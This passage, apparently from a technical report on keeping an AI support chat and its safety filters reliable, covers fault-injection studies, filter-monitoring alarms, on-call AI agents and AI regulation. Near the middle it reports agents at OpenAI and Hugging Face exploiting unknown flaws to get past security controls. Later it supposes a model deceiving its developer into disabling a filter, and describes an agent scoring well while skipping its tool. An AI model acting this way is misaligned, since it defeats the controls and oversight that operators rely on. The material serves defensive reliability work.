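Each test needs repeated runs. If a fault causes a lasting overload in one run out of ten, three runs will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). Real outages also combine faults. One scenario in *MA-Mesh* (2026) does this by stopping agents, altering their prompts and corrupting their messages in the same run. The 16 faults in the table form 96 pairs that affect two different components. The shop can't test them all, so it should start with pairs whose components share a vendor, a database or a login system.

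After that, the shop can repeat some tests on live traffic. Cutting off the filter for 1% of customers for ten minutes affects about 120 messages. This tests whether the switch to the fallback works, but not whether the fallback can handle the full load.

### What agents do under injected faults

Agents notice errors more reliably than wrong data. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put one fault into each run of 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Six models did 1,920 runs, of which 1,694 were usable. The agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when it was an error and in 58.8% when it was a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked. In a further test with two of the models, telling them to check every result made no difference.

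Models that reason at length before acting detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their plans more often, but this did not make them recover more often. All six models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are much less capable than the best current ones, so the gap between errors and wrong data may be smaller today.

Kraishan's study also shows why the shop needs several fault-free runs. Two such runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that figure, timeouts, renamed inputs and wrong values made no clear difference to the final state. Only a missing tool did, with 39.9% of those runs reaching the expected state. A wrong value can still do harm without changing the final state, because the agent may pass it on to the customer.

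Permanent faults also dominate the experiment in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers based their mix of faults on about 13,800 failure reports in the public records of 1,774 tool projects, and 91% of those faults lasted until somebody repaired them. They ran 25 tasks with three agent frameworks and two sizes of one open model, for a total of 1,350 runs. Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most agents still finished but gave worse answers. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

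These results depend heavily on the mix of faults. Public bug reports over-represent lasting faults, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were temporary or intermittent, so the results are weak evidence about brief outages. The protocol in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests recovery from temporary faults. Timeouts, server errors, rate-limit refusals and network failures make up 90% of its mix, and incomplete, malformed or empty responses make up the rest. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) includes both temporary and lasting faults and marks which ones a retry can fix. A retry can fix a short-lived rate limit, for example, but not a suspended account. The shop's fourth column tests faults that a retry can't fix.

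An agent can also get a good score despite a failure. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent converted units from memory instead of using its tool, and the model that graded the answers gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Agents also skipped the tool in runs without faults. For a refund, the shop should therefore calculate goodput from the payment service's records, not from a grade for the agent's reply.

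Messages between agents are also a weak point. *When Messages Go Wrong* reports more than 29,000 runs in which messages could arrive late, damaged or not at all. Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, rising to 76.2% when messages were missing part of their content. Teams in which the final agent received the evidence by a second route succeeded in 53% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the two other arrangements. The second route carried an undamaged copy by design, so the result supports keeping independent copies of the evidence more than it supports any particular way of organising a team. Adding the second route rescued far more runs than switching to a different model.

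Duplicated actions are easier to prevent. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent's actions with crashes and repeated requests. Three simple set-ups each repeated the action in 117 of 200 tests, while a fuller one never repeated it. The fuller set-up recorded each action before starting it, attached a key that the receiving service used to avoid repeating the action, and checked with that service after a crash to find out what had happened. When Xu removed only this check, the system still duplicated nothing, but in all 100 crashes after an action it could not tell whether the action had taken place. The shop's queue tests should therefore also count refunds with unknown outcomes.

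The fuller set-up ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one. On the slower of two test machines it managed three actions a second, which is 15 times what the shop needs if 1% of its 20 messages a second ask for a refund. When Xu made the set-up fail to save its own evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The tests used a simulated service on a single machine, so they don't show how several workers would behave.

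### Messages that a working filter must block

A record of what the system did is little help in finding a filter that has stopped filtering. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify each fault from the record. Each model's top three guesses included the correct fault in at least 23 of 25 cases when a tool failed outright, but in at most one of 25 when a filter was bypassed. Giving the models a fault-free record of the same task for comparison did not help. Better models now exist than the strongest one tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, but a reader who doesn't know what the filter's verdict should have been can't tell a false "safe" from a true one.

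The operator knows the right verdict for a message it wrote itself, so the shop can send one policy-breaking message a minute from a test account and sound an alarm when two in a row get through. If the filter starts to approve everything, the alarm goes off within about two minutes. By then about 2,400 customer messages have gone unscreened, about 7 of which break policy. In the earlier example of a key that expired on a Friday evening, 4.3 million messages went unscreened.

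The alarm goes off only after two misses in a row because even a working filter may occasionally miss a test message. If the filter misses one in a thousand, an alarm on every miss would go off more than once a day. Two misses in a row would happen by chance about once in two years.

The same rule is slow to detect partial faults. If 5% of checks time out and the gateway lets those messages through, it takes an average of 420 test messages, or seven hours, to get two misses in a row. The shop needs a second alarm based on the number of real messages without a verdict, which is 60 a minute at a 5% timeout rate.

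The test messages also have to meet some practical conditions:

- They travel through the gateway like any customer's message. Sent straight to the vendor, they would not reveal a gateway that skips the filter.
- They cover each language and type of violation. If ten messages take turns and a fault affects only one of them, there will never be two misses in a row, so the alarm should also sound when the same message gets through on two successive turns. That can take 20 minutes.
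- Some are harmless and must pass, which catches a filter that blocks everything.
- The test account has no orders and can't pay anyone, in case a message gets through.
- The vendor knows about the account, or it may suspend the shop for repeated violations.

The output filter needs its own test because the input filter should stop these messages before they reach the model. For that test, the gateway can replace the model's reply with a prepared one that contains an invented customer's address.

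Zhang and colleagues did not test such an alarm, so their result shows that one is needed but not how well it would work. The alarm can't show the shop whether the filter still catches new kinds of attack.

### Practising repairs, and letting AI do them

Software tests leave out the people who have to repair the software. Before Cloudflare's emergency-access drill on 7 April 2026, only a handful of its staff could use the backup routes, which reached few tools. To prepare, the company listed the tools that engineers need to see, diagnose and change the system during an outage, then held exercises with small teams. A separate team practised writing updates for customers. Cloudflare does not report how long the staff took or what went wrong, so the drill is a useful model but not evidence of faster repairs. At the shop, an engineer could practise switching to the direct model route while the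 gateway and the usual login are both down, with a colleague timing it.

Some engineers want AI agents to take over much of this work. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that agents should answer every alert first, investigate, fix what they can, and call a person only for something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but warns about incidents that an agent can't handle. The agent may try a fix that makes things worse instead of calling a person. When people do step in, they have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, and the agent may still be making more.

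Hochstein argues that a controller has to be complex to handle many situations, and that this complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict when it fails. As an example of unexpected behaviour, Hochstein cites incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents used unknown software flaws to get past security controls. Hochstein's warning is a prediction, but simpler automation has already behaved unexpectedly. At Jetstack, an automatic repair system kept destroying healthy machines, and at AWS, automatic health checks kept removing working capacity.

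Tane's case is stronger where diagnosis is the slow part. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, engineers became confident of the cause about two hours after the first automated alert. At OpenAI in December 2024, engineers knew the cause within minutes but could not reach the system they had to change, so an agent would have saved little time.

An on-call agent also needs a model, and if it reaches that model through the failed gateway, it stops working when the shop needs it. The agent should have its own route to the model, permission for only a few reversible actions, and a rule to call a person after one failed attempt. The engineers also need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent. The shop can then repeat the 16 tests with the agent switched on to see whether it speeds up or slows down recovery.

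OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a stop for the company's internal jobs. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain frontier training, which resembles constantly testing a filter. These are OpenAI's own commitments, and they don't give its customers a way to halt their agents.

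### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a fallback but does not require one. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and says providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of one of the act's explanatory notes, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation. That is closer to failing closed than to failing open, though the note gives it only as an example. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, covers redundancy and backup plans in its guide to robustness.

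These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The same regulation requires vendors whose filters or gateways are part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A clause on what the component does when it fails would fit naturally into such an agreement, but the regulation does not mention one.

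Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent, and lack adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this. The regulation's notes mention filters as a possible safeguard. An image generator that keeps producing images while its only filter is down could therefore break the law. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether a short outage is enough to violate the ban.

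The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, directly addresses the loss of a vendor. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that covers the vendor's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. The firm must put the plan in writing, test it sufficiently and identify alternatives in advance. A bank would probably have to plan for the closure of an outside filter used in its payment system, but probably not for the closure of one used in a chat about opening hours.

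In the United States, the closest equivalent is voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST. GOVERN 6.2 of its AI Risk Management Framework recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. In its 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests testing fallbacks and notes that they can be manual.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but a filter outage alone would not count. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of incident:

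1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as help with weapons of mass destruction.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
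4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer would not have to report a filter crash that lasted a day and hurt nobody, but it might have to report a model that tricked it into switching the filter off, even if nobody was hurt. Reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

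New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, which could have covered some filter outages. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so an outage alone would probably not be reportable in New York either.

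| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from | Duty when a layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to faults, with backups as one option |
| AI Act, ban on certain image systems | Providers of AI that could produce the banned images | December 2026 | Safeguards that work reliably |
| DORA | EU financial firms | January 2025 | Tested exit plans for critical or important functions |
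| NIST GOVERN 6.2 | Nobody (voluntary) | 2023 | Contingency processes |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | January 2026 | A report, if the incident is one of the four kinds |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | A report within 72 hours of a critical incident |
| OpenAI's halt system | OpenAI (its own commitment) | November 2026 | A halt to a job's model output within 35 seconds |

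None of these rules requires the shop to have a fallback for its support chat, because the chat is not a high-risk use and the shop is neither a financial firm nor a developer of frontier models. General data-protection law still applies, so an EU shop may have to notify its regulator within 72 hours if an unscreened message exposes a customer's address. For everything else, the shop depends on its contracts. DORA also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the vendor keeps the service running. A filter vendor that sells to banks for such functions should already have suitable terms, and the shop can ask for them.
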